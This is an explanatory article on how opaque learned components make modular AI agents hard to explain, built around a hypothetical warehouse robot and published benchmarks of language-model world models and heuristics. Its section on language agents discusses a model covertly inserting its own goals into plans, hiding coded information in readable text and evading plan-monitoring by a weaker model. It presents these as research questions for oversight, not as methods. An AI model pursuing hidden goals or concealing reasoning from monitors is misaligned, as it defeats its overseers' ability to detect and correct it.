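# Opacity in modular AI agents whose parts are learned models

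## What is a modular agent, and what does it mean for a part of it to be opaque?

A modular AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through several components, each with a name, a stated job, and defined inputs and outputs. For example, one component might turn an instruction into a formal goal, another might predict what an action will lead to, and a third might score the resulting plan. Engineers draw such a system as boxes joined by arrows, and most people can follow the drawing. In many current agents, however, some or all of the boxes contain neural networks, and nobody wrote down the rules those networks follow. Designers have often expected modular agents to be easier to understand than one large network. How true this is depends on what a person can find out about each component.

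### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a very long piece of arithmetic. Its simplest ancestor, the perceptron of 1958, multiplies each input by a number (a weight), adds up the results, and outputs one if the sum passes a threshold and zero if it doesn't. Modern networks stack many layers of such units. A training program, not a person, sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce it. Creel (2020) points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a machine learning system therefore involves two algorithms: engineers write the one that guides the learning, and the learning produces the other.

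A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. It writes by repeatedly predicting a fragment and adding it to the text. Anthropic's post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how the model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words. The activations depend on the input, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed from one run to the next. Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, told its newsletter The Algorithm in 2026 that today's models consist of hundreds of billions of numbers, and that a printout of even a medium-sized one would cover a city the size of San Francisco.

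Size is only part of what makes a network opaque. Anyone who has the weights of a small image classifier can calculate every unit's response to a new picture by hand and arrive at the network's answer. Creel grants this, but notes that the calculation doesn't explain why the network got the picture right or how much each unit contributed. A programmer can see why a robot goes to its charger by reading the line of ordinary code that sends it there when the battery drops below 20 percent, but can't read a reason like that from a weight of 0.037 between two units.

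Creel gives an example of a learned association that could have gone unnoticed in a network's weights. Google researchers took a network that could recognise dumbbells, started from random noise, and repeatedly kept whichever small change the network rated as closer to "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps attached. The researchers guessed that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel thinks they probably wouldn't have discovered the association from the network's correct answers alone.

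As of 2026, specialists with access to a language model's internals can read part of what goes on inside it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a set of internal patterns in Claude, each tied to a word. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" becomes active, although the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, which is good evidence that "spider" was a real intermediate step. But these patterns hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Anthropic's other method trains a copy of the model to describe activations in sentences, which sometimes contain invented details.

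### The parts of an agent

There is no standard parts list. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give a compact account of what passes between the parts in a typical agent with a language model at its centre. At each step *t* the agent receives a partial observation Oₜ of its surroundings. It then updates its memory from the old memory, the new observation, the previous plan Z and the feedback E on the previous action:

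Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

The language model produces a new plan from the memory and the observation, and then an action from the plan and the memory:

Zₜ ~ P(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ; θ)  Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ; θ)

The environment changes, returns feedback Eₜ, and the loop starts again. The sign "~" means that the model draws the plan at random from possible plans with different probabilities, so the same memory and observation can lead to different plans on different runs. θ stands for the model's weights. Engineers can save observations, memories, plans, actions and feedback to a file and read them afterwards. They can save θ too, but a printout of it would be the size of San Francisco, which is too much for anyone to read.

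Other designs divide the work more finely. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) summarises Yann LeCun's proposal for a future system. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes sequences of actions, and a world model predicts the states those actions would bring about. A cost module rates the predicted states, a short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a configurator sets up all the other modules for the task at hand. The cost module contains an intrinsic cost, which represents basic needs such as avoiding pain, and a critic, which learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. The notes describe only the intrinsic cost as hard-wired by the designer, so an agent with clearly labelled modules may still contain few rules that a person wrote.

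Ordinary software, called the harness, surrounds the learned parts. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat an agent as a configured system made up of the model, the harness, the environment, and the person or institution that delegates the task. They list prompts, memory, tool descriptions, planners, checking routines, retry logic, and the handling of passwords and permissions as parts of the harness. They stress that changing the commands a model can use, or the form in which it receives feedback, can alter the outcome even when the weights stay the same. The readable code around a model therefore explains some of an agent's behaviour that an account of the model alone would miss.

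### A warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse robot with the usual parts receives this instruction at 16:40: "Clear the loading bay before six, and keep the fire exit free." Its goal parser writes in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard notation for describing actions, starting states and goals to planning programs. Its heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal, so the search can try the promising options first.

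| Component | Its job | What it passes on in this run | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns camera images into a list of objects and places | Nine pallets in the bay, nothing at the fire exit | Learned (vision network) |
| Goal parser | Turns the instruction into a PDDL goal file | No pallet in the bay, fire exit free, deadline 18:00 | Learned (language model) |
| Memory | Stores the goal, the object list and the moves so far | Whichever entries another component requests | Ordinary code |
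| World model | Predicts the state that follows from a move | "Pallet 4 to aisle C: six minutes, aisle C then full" | Learned (neural network) |
| Heuristic | Estimates the distance from a state to the goal | "About 55 minutes of work left" | Learned (neural network) |
| Critic | Scores a finished plan against the instruction | 0.91 out of 1 | Learned (second language model) |
| Controller | Calls the others in a fixed order, searches for a plan, accepts it if the critic's score is above 0.8, drives the motors | Motor commands | Ordinary code |

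In this robot the controller is a fixed program. In many agents a language model also decides which component runs next.

The robot emptied the bay by 17:48, but at 17:10 it set pallet 7 down in front of the fire exit and left it there for eleven minutes while it moved two others. The warehouse manager wants to know why it put the pallet there.

### What "opaque" means

Most of the philosophical discussion starts from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). On this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, those that bear on whether to trust the result). The process is *essentially* opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, whose computations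 are too fast and complex for anyone to check each element.

Opacity on this account is a relation between a process and a person. The robot's controller is opaque to a manager who can't read code and much less so to the engineer who wrote it. The goal parser is opaque to both. The account is awkward because it counts a process as opaque to anyone who doesn't know all of its relevant elements. Hardly anyone knows all of them for anything that runs on a computer, so the strict definition puts the controller and the goal parser in the same class. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. The philosopher Claus Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise, which allows methods to be compared.

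Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning, which Creel quotes, traces the opacity of learned components to a mismatch between training and human reasoning. Training optimises over an enormous number of dimensions at once, while people reason at a much smaller scale and in terms of meanings. Creel concentrates on opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access, and sets aside the kinds that arise because a company keeps its code secret or a user never learned to program.

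A working definition of opacity for agents can combine Humphreys's idea that opacity depends on a person with Beisbart's focus on why a result came about. A component is opaque to the extent that there is no explanation a person can use for why it gave a particular output.

### Three kinds of transparency

Creel's own contribution is to split transparency according to what a person knows about a program.

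Functional transparency is knowledge of a program's algorithm, the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. A climate model can lack functional transparency even when its written design is clear, because years of local patches, added only because they made it run, have changed what it computes.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew what two standard software packages were meant to calculate, but when they ran the same model through both and compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had not known about.

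Run transparency is knowledge of one particular execution of a program, on its actual hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the program won't show whether this happened on a given flight.

Creel argues that each kind of transparency can be present without the others. Humphreys had suggested that breaking a model into acceptable steps would also yield an understanding of the whole. Creel replies that decomposition is easy. Programmers already write most code in modules, and a person may be able to trace every module without understanding what they accomplish together. In a deep network, the units are so small and numerous that a map of them explains almost nothing. Someone with the weights and the input may in principle be able to trace the entire run and still lack functional transparency.

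### Four questions to ask of an agent

Creel's scheme describes one program at a time, and an agent is several programs of different sorts wired together. Carried over to an agent, it yields four questions:

1. Which parts ran, and in what order?
2. What did each part pass on?
3. Why did a part give the output it gave?
4. What would the part do with another input?

Knowing which parts ran takes knowledge of the agent's structure and some knowledge of the run, while knowing what they passed on takes only knowledge of the run. The remaining two questions both concern functional transparency, but they need separating because answering one does not answer the other. Creel gives the example of a program in which a person can trace only the path that immediately produces an error message. The person understands that path fully but understands the rest of the program no better than before. An agent's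 legibility to a given person is how far that person can answer the four questions about it.

The manager can begin with the agent diagram, which shows that the goal parser feeds the controller and that the critic scores every plan before the motors move. Because the controller calls the parts in a fixed order, the manager can tell almost completely from the diagram which parts ran and when, but not how many plans the critic rejected before accepting one.

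The manager needs the trace, which is the record of the run, for that and for everything the parts passed to each other. According to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026), a trace usually holds the agent's actions, its tool calls and their results, timestamps, and intermediate states. The instruction said to keep the fire exit free, but the goal file in the robot's trace lists "fire exit free" only as a condition that must hold when the plan is finished. A plan that blocks the exit for eleven minutes and then clears it satisfies the file, so the controller, which is ordinary code, did what its programmer intended. The critic received that plan together with the original instruction and scored it 0.91.

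Vineis and colleagues present a method for extracting more from a trace. It splits a task into separate requirements. At each step, it checks whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled, and whether the trace contains evidence that it is. It keeps the agent's own statements separate from what the environment returned. If the robot drove on to pallet 8 as though the exit were free, and no camera reading after 17:10 supported that, the method would flag a mismatch. The researchers caution that a flag marks a gap between behaviour and recorded evidence, and does not by itself establish that a tool failed or that the agent's information was wrong.

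The manager now knows which component wrote the faulty line and which one let it through. The trace doesn't show why the parser turned "keep" into a condition on the final state, or why the critic gave a score of 0.91. Asking either model to explain its output would produce more text from the same weights. But the engineer can open the controller's file, find the threshold of 0.8, and say why the plan passed.

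The engineer can also state in advance that the controller would have rejected a plan with a score of 0.79, but cannot make a comparable statement about how the parser will handle a new sentence. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, in a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". The engineer could feed the parser a new sentence, such as "Never block the fire exit while you clear the bay", and look at the goal file that comes out. That would show how the parser handles that sentence, at least on that run, but not how it will handle the different wording that tomorrow's shift manager uses.

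## Why were modular agents expected to be easier to understand?

The expectation came from engineering, where people have long handled complicated systems by dividing them into parts. In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon explained that this works when a system is "nearly decomposable", meaning that the interactions between its parts are weak compared with the interactions within each part.

Simon's example is a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate fairly well, and the partitions between the cubicles in a room hardly insulate at all. For a given temperature difference, heat therefore flows quickly between neighbouring cubicles in the same room and slowly between neighbours on either side of a room wall. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out within hours, while the whole building takes days. After those first hours,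 one temperature reading per room is enough to describe how the building will change. Someone can therefore study one room largely on its own, because the other rooms affect it only through their average temperature.

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) applied similar thinking to software. He listed comprehensibility among the benefits that programmers expected of modules: "it should be possible to study the system one module at a time". He then compared two designs for a small program that indexes lines of text. The first follows a flowchart, with one module for each step. In the second, each module hides one design decision. For example, one module stores the text, and the others call a function CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r*. If a programmer changes how the computer packs characters into memory, they must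 change every module in the first design, but only the storage module in the second. Parnas judged that people could understand the first design only as a whole, though he called this judgement subjective.

The description of CHAR specifies the output for every permitted input, so a programmer can use the function without looking inside. A learned component usually has no such specification. The warehouse robot's goal parser has a label, an input format (an English sentence) and an output format (a PDDL file), and its designers can require well-formed PDDL. But they have no specification of which file each possible instruction should produce. If they had one, they could probably write the parser as ordinary code.

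The robot also doesn't meet Simon's condition. Only a few lines of text pass from its goal parser to its controller, but their effect is not weak. The parser's handling of a single word, "keep", left the fire exit blocked for eleven minutes.

### What the designers promised

Several researchers have proposed modular agents in which people could read or control something important, but they differ a good deal on what that should be.

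Subbarao Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo design relies least on the language model. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), the model contributes approximate knowledge and candidate plans, and external verifiers check the plans against a formal model of the task. One complaint behind the design, reported in *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), is that some claimed planning successes came from tasks whose subgoals don't interfere with each other, and others from people who kept prompting until they liked the plan. The claim that LLMs can't plan was about the models of 2024, but the case for external verification doesn't depend on it, because any plan a sound verifier accepts is correct, however it was produced. This guarantee covers only the formal goal and doesn't make the plan easier to understand. A sound verifier would have passed the robot's plan,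 because the plan satisfied the goal file.

Yann LeCun's 2022 architecture is meant to have readable goals. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the output of its cost module as a single number, the agent's predicted discomfort. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and covers things like damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints on behaviour. Steven Byrnes's critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes LeCun's reason for keeping this cost out of training, which is to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The critic and the world model, however, are trained, and Dawid and LeCun explain that the world model may learn mainly by predicting hidden parts of its input from visible parts. A person could therefore read the built-in costs, but not why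 the critic forecasts a high cost or why the world model predicts a collision. Dawid and LeCun add that all the modules are differentiable, so training can pass error signals back through the whole chain. Nothing in such training pushes the messages between modules towards a form that people can read.

Eric Drexler's role architectures are meant to produce plans that people can read. They divide an ambitious task among models that propose, evaluate and carry out plans, while people make the choices. Each model works on short tasks with set inputs and a limited range of actions. A plan has to name concrete actions, and evaluators can favour plans whose explanations hold up under scrutiny. People do not have to follow how the models arrived at a proposal, and the models working on it may exchange messages that people cannot read.

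Cognitive scientist Seth Herd describes "language model cognitive architectures", which combine a language model with tools, a searchable record of past events, and a script that sets subgoals, checks whether each succeeded, and restates the main goal. These systems plan in English, which Herd considers a very large advantage for anyone who wants to inspect them. Herd also acknowledges that English text can conceal coded information, that a model's output may not reflect the processing behind it, and that the transcripts will soon be too long for people to read unaided.

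### An agent built from six prompts

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) built and tested a design of this general kind, the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*. It has six modules, each a separate instance of a language model whose prompt describes its role and gives at most three examples. The TaskDecomposer sets a subgoal. The Actor proposes moves, and the Monitor rejects any that break the rules and sends back an explanation. The Predictor predicts the state after each remaining move, and the Evaluator estimates how many steps that state is from the goal. The program looks ahead along a few branches in this way and picks the move that leads to the best predicted state. The Orchestrator decides when the agent has reached a subgoal or the final goal.

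The motive was performance. According to the version in Nature Communications, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, language models can often carry out these functions one at a time but struggle to coordinate them. In a talk of the same title, Easterbrook and Momennejad gave the headline results. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, GPT-4 alone solved 11 percent of problems and MAP solved 74 percent. On four-step routes through a building described in text, the best competing method reached 50 percent and MAP 95 percent. Mondal and colleagues also compared MAP with GPT-4 prompted with worked, step-by-step examples:

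| Task | GPT-4 with worked examples | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Moving goods between cities by truck and plane | 17% | 24% |
| Block-stacking with arbitrary names for objects and actions | 10.6% | 27.4% |
| Finding the best reward in a larger graph than the examples showed | 65% | 80% |
| Questions that need several steps of reasoning | 84.7% | 87.7% |

The division of labour clearly helped GPT-4, a model from 2023. But these experiments measured solved problems and invalid moves, not whether a person could explain or predict MAP's choices. Mondal and colleagues call the modules "black-box". Each module uses the whole of GPT-4, and only the prompts make one a Monitor and another an Evaluator.

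### Beliefs and desires in a text file

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the strongest claim, writing in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest that "Language agents are interpretable." Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory covering their occupation, relationships and goals. A program records the inhabitant's observations as sentences in a memory file. A language model scores these memories for importance, selects the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The conclusions and the plan go into the same file. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

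Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the fact that we explain people's actions by what they believed and wanted, without looking at their neurons. A language agent stores its beliefs, desires and plans as sentences, and the program around the model gives each sentence its role. Anyone can therefore open the file, read what the agent wants and how it plans to get it, and explain its actions in the same familiar way. One could also ask GPT-4 for the pros and cons of a plan, and they expect its answers to correlate reliably with the changes it would make to the plan in other circumstances. They do not present this as an experimental result.

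They place a language agent's beliefs, desires and plans at what they call the personal level. They accept that many of the "subpersonal" network computations that generate a plan remain uninterpretable, but so do the connections between neurons that underlie human planning. In their view, we can avoid this problem with language agents in the same way we avoid it with people.

Joe Carlsmith's estimates imply a roughly 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of artificial general intelligence, if someone develops it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini calculate that language agents could reduce this to about 0.05 percent, or to 1.9 percent on a more modest estimate. They attribute part of the reduction to the fact that an agent that writes down a plan to seek power would be easy to detect and disable.

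The step about roles is the doubtful one. A harness can ensure that the sentence "I want to win the election" reaches the model whenever it plans, but the model's weights determine whether the plan depends on that sentence the way a person's conduct depends on a desire.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the possibility that a model develops its own goals and inserts them into the agent's plans. They reply that nobody tells the model that an agent acts on what it writes, so it has no incentive to mislead and no way to tell which answers would steer the agent. They add that because the model's weights stay fixed while the agent runs, any long-term scheme would have to be written in the memory file, where people could find it.

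The first part of this reply doesn't fit the agents of 2026. Developers now train language models to act as agents, and an agent's prompt typically states an objective and lists the available tools. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* describes agentic systems as those in which the model itself determines which actions to take, in what order and with which tools. A model can hardly make these choices without information that its outputs lead to actions. Even MAP, an older design, gives each instance a description of its role.

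The point about fixed weights holds up better, but it doesn't account for tendencies that training has already put into the weights. Such a tendency is present at every call, so it can bias each day's plan without leaving any note in memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest having a weaker model such as GPT-4 grade every plan for danger before the agent acts. This doesn't require keeping the planning model uninformed, but it works only if the written plan contains whatever makes the plan dangerous.

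### Would any capable system be readable?

Some writers on AI safety blame the opacity of current AI on its "giant inscrutable matrices", the blocks of numbers that make up a network, and would prefer agents built from something else. Byrnes considers how such an agent would get the vast number of facts it needs, such as that tyres are usually black. If programmers write all of these into the code, along with the exceptions for unusual tyres and muddy ones, the code becomes too long for anyone to understand. If a learning algorithm picks them up instead, the algorithm may be short and clear, but GPT-3's learning algorithm was too, and it still produced 175 billion weights that are hard to understand.

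Replacing the weights with 175 billion arrows in a diagram of causes and effects would not obviously help either. An arrow of strength 0.034 between two numbered nodes is no easier to interpret than a weight. Labels, which Byrnes's arrows lack, would make any single arrow easier to read. But someone would have to attach billions of them correctly, and a reader would still have to work out how thousands of arrows combined to produce one output. An agent diagram avoids this problem by labelling only half a dozen boxes, and the billions of weights inside them stay unlabelled.

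The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn defends the use of matrices, arguing that there may be no alternative because every general intelligence we know of, animal or artificial, consists of enormous numbers of simple connected units. Among such systems, matrices on a digital computer are comparatively easy to inspect because they run synchronously and anyone with the file can read each weight, which nobody can do with living tissue. 1a3orn also argues that language models are hard to understand mainly because the world they have to represent is complicated, and that any system that predicted all of human writing equally well would have to represent the same complexity.

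The argument about subject matter is a prediction about systems that nobody has built, and it probably understates how much the networks themselves contribute to the opacity. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention superposition, where a single unit stores unrelated information, such as information about dogs and about cars. This difficulty comes partly from how the network stores information, as well as from the world it describes. 1a3orn agrees that modularity can help. Separating a world model from a value function would probably make an agent easier to interpret, as long as the two don't share gradients, the error signals that adjust weights in training. Showing the two as separate modules in a diagram isn't enough to meet this condition, and MAP doesn't meet it because all its modules use the same GPT-4.

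One answer to Byrnes is to restrict how people build AI. Programmers who need secure software choose languages and patterns that make proofs manageable, rather than trying to prove an arbitrary program harmless afterwards. But nobody has found a way to put broad knowledge of the world into a form that allows such proofs, and learned systems outperformed hand-written rules in image recognition, speech and translation.

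Another answer is that only the agent's values need to be readable, not its world model. An agent that knows far more than its designers will hold beliefs they can't follow, but a statement of what it should achieve might still be short. LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost is one such design. However, values refer to things in the world. A rule against harming people depends on how the agent has learned to represent people, so anyone who wants to check the rule must be able to read that part of the world model, which further training may change. Strange beliefs can also lead an agent with a readable goal to act in unexpected ways. An agent that wants only paperclips might do almost anything if it believed it lived in a simulation whose operators would make real paperclips in return.

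### Three premises

The proposals leave much of what happens inside the learned components unexamined. Instead, they give people a diagram of the agent, the labels on its boxes and the messages that pass between them. Explaining the agent's behaviour from these relies on three premises.

1. **The diagram matches execution.** The parts run in the order drawn, and nothing that matters passes between them by another route. A fixed controller can secure the order. An agent whose model chooses the next step as it goes may have a diagram that shows little more than a model, some tools and a loop.
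2. **Each part does its labelled job.** A critic has to score plans against the instruction and not, for instance, reward confident wording. Removing a part gives some evidence: when Mondal and colleagues took out MAP's Monitor, 31 percent of moves were invalid, against none with it. This shows that the Monitor filters out illegal moves in that puzzle, but not how it would judge moves in a different task.
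3. **Messages carry the real reasons.** What a part passes on has to reflect what in fact produced its output. The warehouse critic's 0.91 contains no reasons at all. Had the critic written a paragraph in defence of the plan, the manager would have had something to read, but would still have needed grounds for thinking that the score came from the considerations in the paragraph.

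## What can be read when a language model predicts, estimates or judges inside an agent?

The warehouse robot's trace contains the states its world model predicted, its heuristic's estimates of the work left, and its critic's score. Suppose language models produce all of these, as they do in some agents. A person can read every entry, but some are much easier to check than others. Camera images soon show whether a pallet ended up where the world model predicted, but nothing in the warehouse measures whether a plan deserved the critic's score of 0.91.

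### Predicting the next state

A planning program has to know what an action would lead to before it can compare plans. Traditional planners work this out from rules that a person wrote. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, got the answer from a language model. Their method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), builds a tree of possible futures in which each state is a short text, such as a description of which block stands on which. The program repeats four steps:

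1. It follows the tree from the current state to the end of a promising branch.
2. There it prompts the model for several possible actions. It then prompts the same model, with different instructions, for the state each action would produce.
3. It continues from one of these states in the same way until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
4. It uses the scores collected along the path to update its estimate of every action on it.

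In the first step, the program picks the action *a* in state *s* with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(c))

Q is the action's estimated future reward. N(s) counts the program's visits to the state, and N(c) counts its visits to the state that the action leads to. The second term is therefore large for actions the program has rarely tried, and the weight *w* sets how much that term contributes.

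The model can also supply the scores. A score can be the probability the model assigns to an action, or the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" after the question "Is this reasoning step correct?" RAP solved 64 percent of block-stacking problems on average, while ordinary step-by-step prompting failed on almost all of them.

Later systems apply the same idea to computers and phones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the history and the current action. It covers seven domains, including web search and Android. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a policy proposes several actions during training, and a world model predicts the next observation for each. The program uses these predictions to estimate the value of each action. The "state" here is the text in the agent's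 prompt, and neither model has access to the simulator's internal state.

A trace of such a search can explain much about the plan. If the robot's trace reads "Pallet 4 to aisle C: six minutes, aisle C then full", the manager can see why the plan sends pallet 5 somewhere else. But the trace doesn't show why the model predicted that aisle C would fill up. And if the search rejects a move because of a bad prediction, the robot never makes the move, so no camera footage can show that the prediction was wrong.

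### How accurate are the predictions?

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as simulators of five text environments. They gave each model a real history and an action, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the environment's response exactly. They also trained small models on tens of thousands of recorded interactions from each environment. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with three examples, to a trained model with seven billion weights.

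| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | Small model, trained | Consistency over whole tasks (trained model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

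For the last column, agents worked through whole tasks inside the simulator, and the researchers then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. A ratio of 0.96 means the replayed actions succeeded 96 percent as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start. The exact-match scores somewhat understate the simulator's accuracy, especially for TextWorld, where different wordings can describe the same state.

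Other studies also find large gains from training. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a rise from 16.8 to 76.2 percent in ALFWorld, measured by the same criterion that the training rewarded. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls the gap between prompted and trained simulators one of the field's most consistent findings. Results also depend on the form of the question. In *R-WoM* (2025), models only had to pick the true next observation from two candidates, and they were right more than 75 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing.

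*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying results for anyone who relies on a trace. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the complete current state of a software environment, a command, and the code that carries out the command. Each model had to predict the message the command would return and every change to the stored state. The 400 samples came from 167 environments, and the researchers ran the code to get the correct answers.

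When a command changed nothing, the models predicted the resulting state almost perfectly. When it did change something, they got the whole new state right in only 10 to 23 percent of cases, or 19 to 25 percent with extended reasoning. Their messages were much more accurate, and for five of the seven models 64 to 82 percent matched exactly. When a command changed at least three things and the model got the new state wrong, four of the models still produced exactly the right message in half or more of cases. A person who reads "task completed" in such a trace therefore can't tell from the message that the model has the state wrong.

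Some of these misses were unavoidable, because the correct state included the clock time at which the real program ran. That doesn't explain all of them. One command added three wildlife observations to a database. GPT-5.4, Gemini and GLM-5 predicted that the database would reject all three for invalid latitudes, although one was 38.75, which is valid. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted a rejection for duplicates submitted within a minute of each other, but the observations were more than eleven days apart. The code contained neither rule. In an agent, predictions like these would put a clear, specific but false reason into the trace, and the search would drop a good action because of it.

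### Twenty steps ahead

Small error rates add up over a long plan. If a world model predicts each step correctly with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it predicts *n* steps in a row correctly with probability pⁿ. A model that is right 97 percent of the time at each step therefore predicts a whole 20-step plan correctly only about 54 percent of the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). To reach 90 percent, it would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time at each step.

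Real errors are rarely independent. A wrong prediction becomes the input for the next one, which makes further errors more likely. But errors also cluster in difficult situations, so more of the other runs have none.

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can predict how a change to a small software service, such as a bank ledger, affects its later responses. Each of its 255 scenarios presents a service and one change to its code or stored data, and the model must predict the responses to 40 future calls. Zhang ran every call with and without the change, and scored the responses that the change affected separately. When the prompt supplied the correct answers to earlier calls, four models got 54 to 62 percent of these responses right. When they had to build on their own earlier predictions, they got 25 to 33 percent. In the typical scenario, the first mistake came at the second or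 third call. Only DeepSeek V4-Flash predicted all 40 responses correctly in any scenario, and it did so in 3 of the 255.

These percentages will soon be out of date. Switching on reasoning raised DeepSeek V4-Flash's score from 62 to 81 percent when it could see the correct earlier answers. Without them, its score rose only from 25 to 35 percent, so reasoning alone didn't close the gap between the two conditions.

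Checking against the real world helps much more. In WebShop, Li and colleagues found that the simulator drifted mainly because it had to invent search results. When they started it with real results, the consistency ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The warehouse robot could take a new camera reading after each move and plan again. Its trace would then contain a prediction and an observation for every move, and an engineer could find the first place where they differ.

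### Estimating the distance to the goal

A heuristic's output is a single number. A common search method, A*, adds this number to the cost of the route so far and always extends the route with the lowest estimated total. Suppose the robot has two ways to clear the last pallets, with costs counted in moves:

| Route | Cost so far | Model's estimate of the rest | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
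| A | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 11 | 5 |

The search extends route A. If the model's estimates along A are accurate, the estimated total stays at 8 moves until the route reaches the goal. Route B's estimated total is still 11, so the search stops and returns the 8-move plan without exploring B further. B needed only 3 more moves, for a total of 5.

A* is guaranteed to find an optimal plan only if its heuristic never overestimates the distance to the goal. Engineers can sometimes prove this for a handwritten heuristic. When a language model supplies the estimates, they can test it on many states but have no comparable proof.

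The trace of this run contains the figure of 9 but no reason for it. The model may have assumed that aisle C was closed, or it may have misread a pallet number. The trace doesn't contain the true figure of 3, because the search never went down route B. The robot clears the bay, so the run looks like a success. To discover the error, someone would have to suspect it and search route B separately.

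A bad heuristic does less damage than a bad world model. If the predicted states are right, the eight-move plan still reaches the goal, and the robot wastes only three moves. A bad model does more damage when it chooses the actions itself. In *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (2025), a language model selects the actions for a local search that controls an agent in a household. A trace of such a search can record which action the model selected, but the selection alone doesn't explain why the model didn't select the others.

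### Writing the heuristic beforehand

A language model can also write a program that computes the estimate, so the search doesn't have to call the model. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave models the PDDL description of a type of task, two example tasks, and sample heuristics for other types. They asked 25 times for a heuristic written as a Python function, ran all 25 functions on training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most.

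The researchers tested the chosen functions on 720 new tasks of eight types, most of them much larger than the training tasks. A simple planner built for teaching solved 373 tasks with functions written by DeepSeek R1, and 243 with a standard general-purpose heuristic. The best traditional heuristic in a much faster planner, written in C++, solved 324, and a leading method that learns heuristics from data solved 371. Results varied between types of task. On a floor-painting puzzle called Floortile, DeepSeek R1's function solved only 4 of 90 tasks, while the standard heuristic solved 10. All the experiments together cost about seven dollars in model fees.

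The function for block-stacking adds 1 for each misplaced block that the goal mentions, plus 2 for every block on top of it. A misplaced block with three others on it contributes 7. The function can overestimate, and a reader can see how this might happen from the function itself, but not from the 9 in the robot's trace. A block that sits above two misplaced blocks counts twice, although moving it once may help to free both.

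An engineer can also run code like this on any other state to see what the component would do, and it gives the same answer every time for the same state. Corrêa and colleagues asked the models to describe each calculation in a comment. Although the models wrote these comments, a reader can compare them with the code line by line, which isn't possible when a model explains a number it has just produced.

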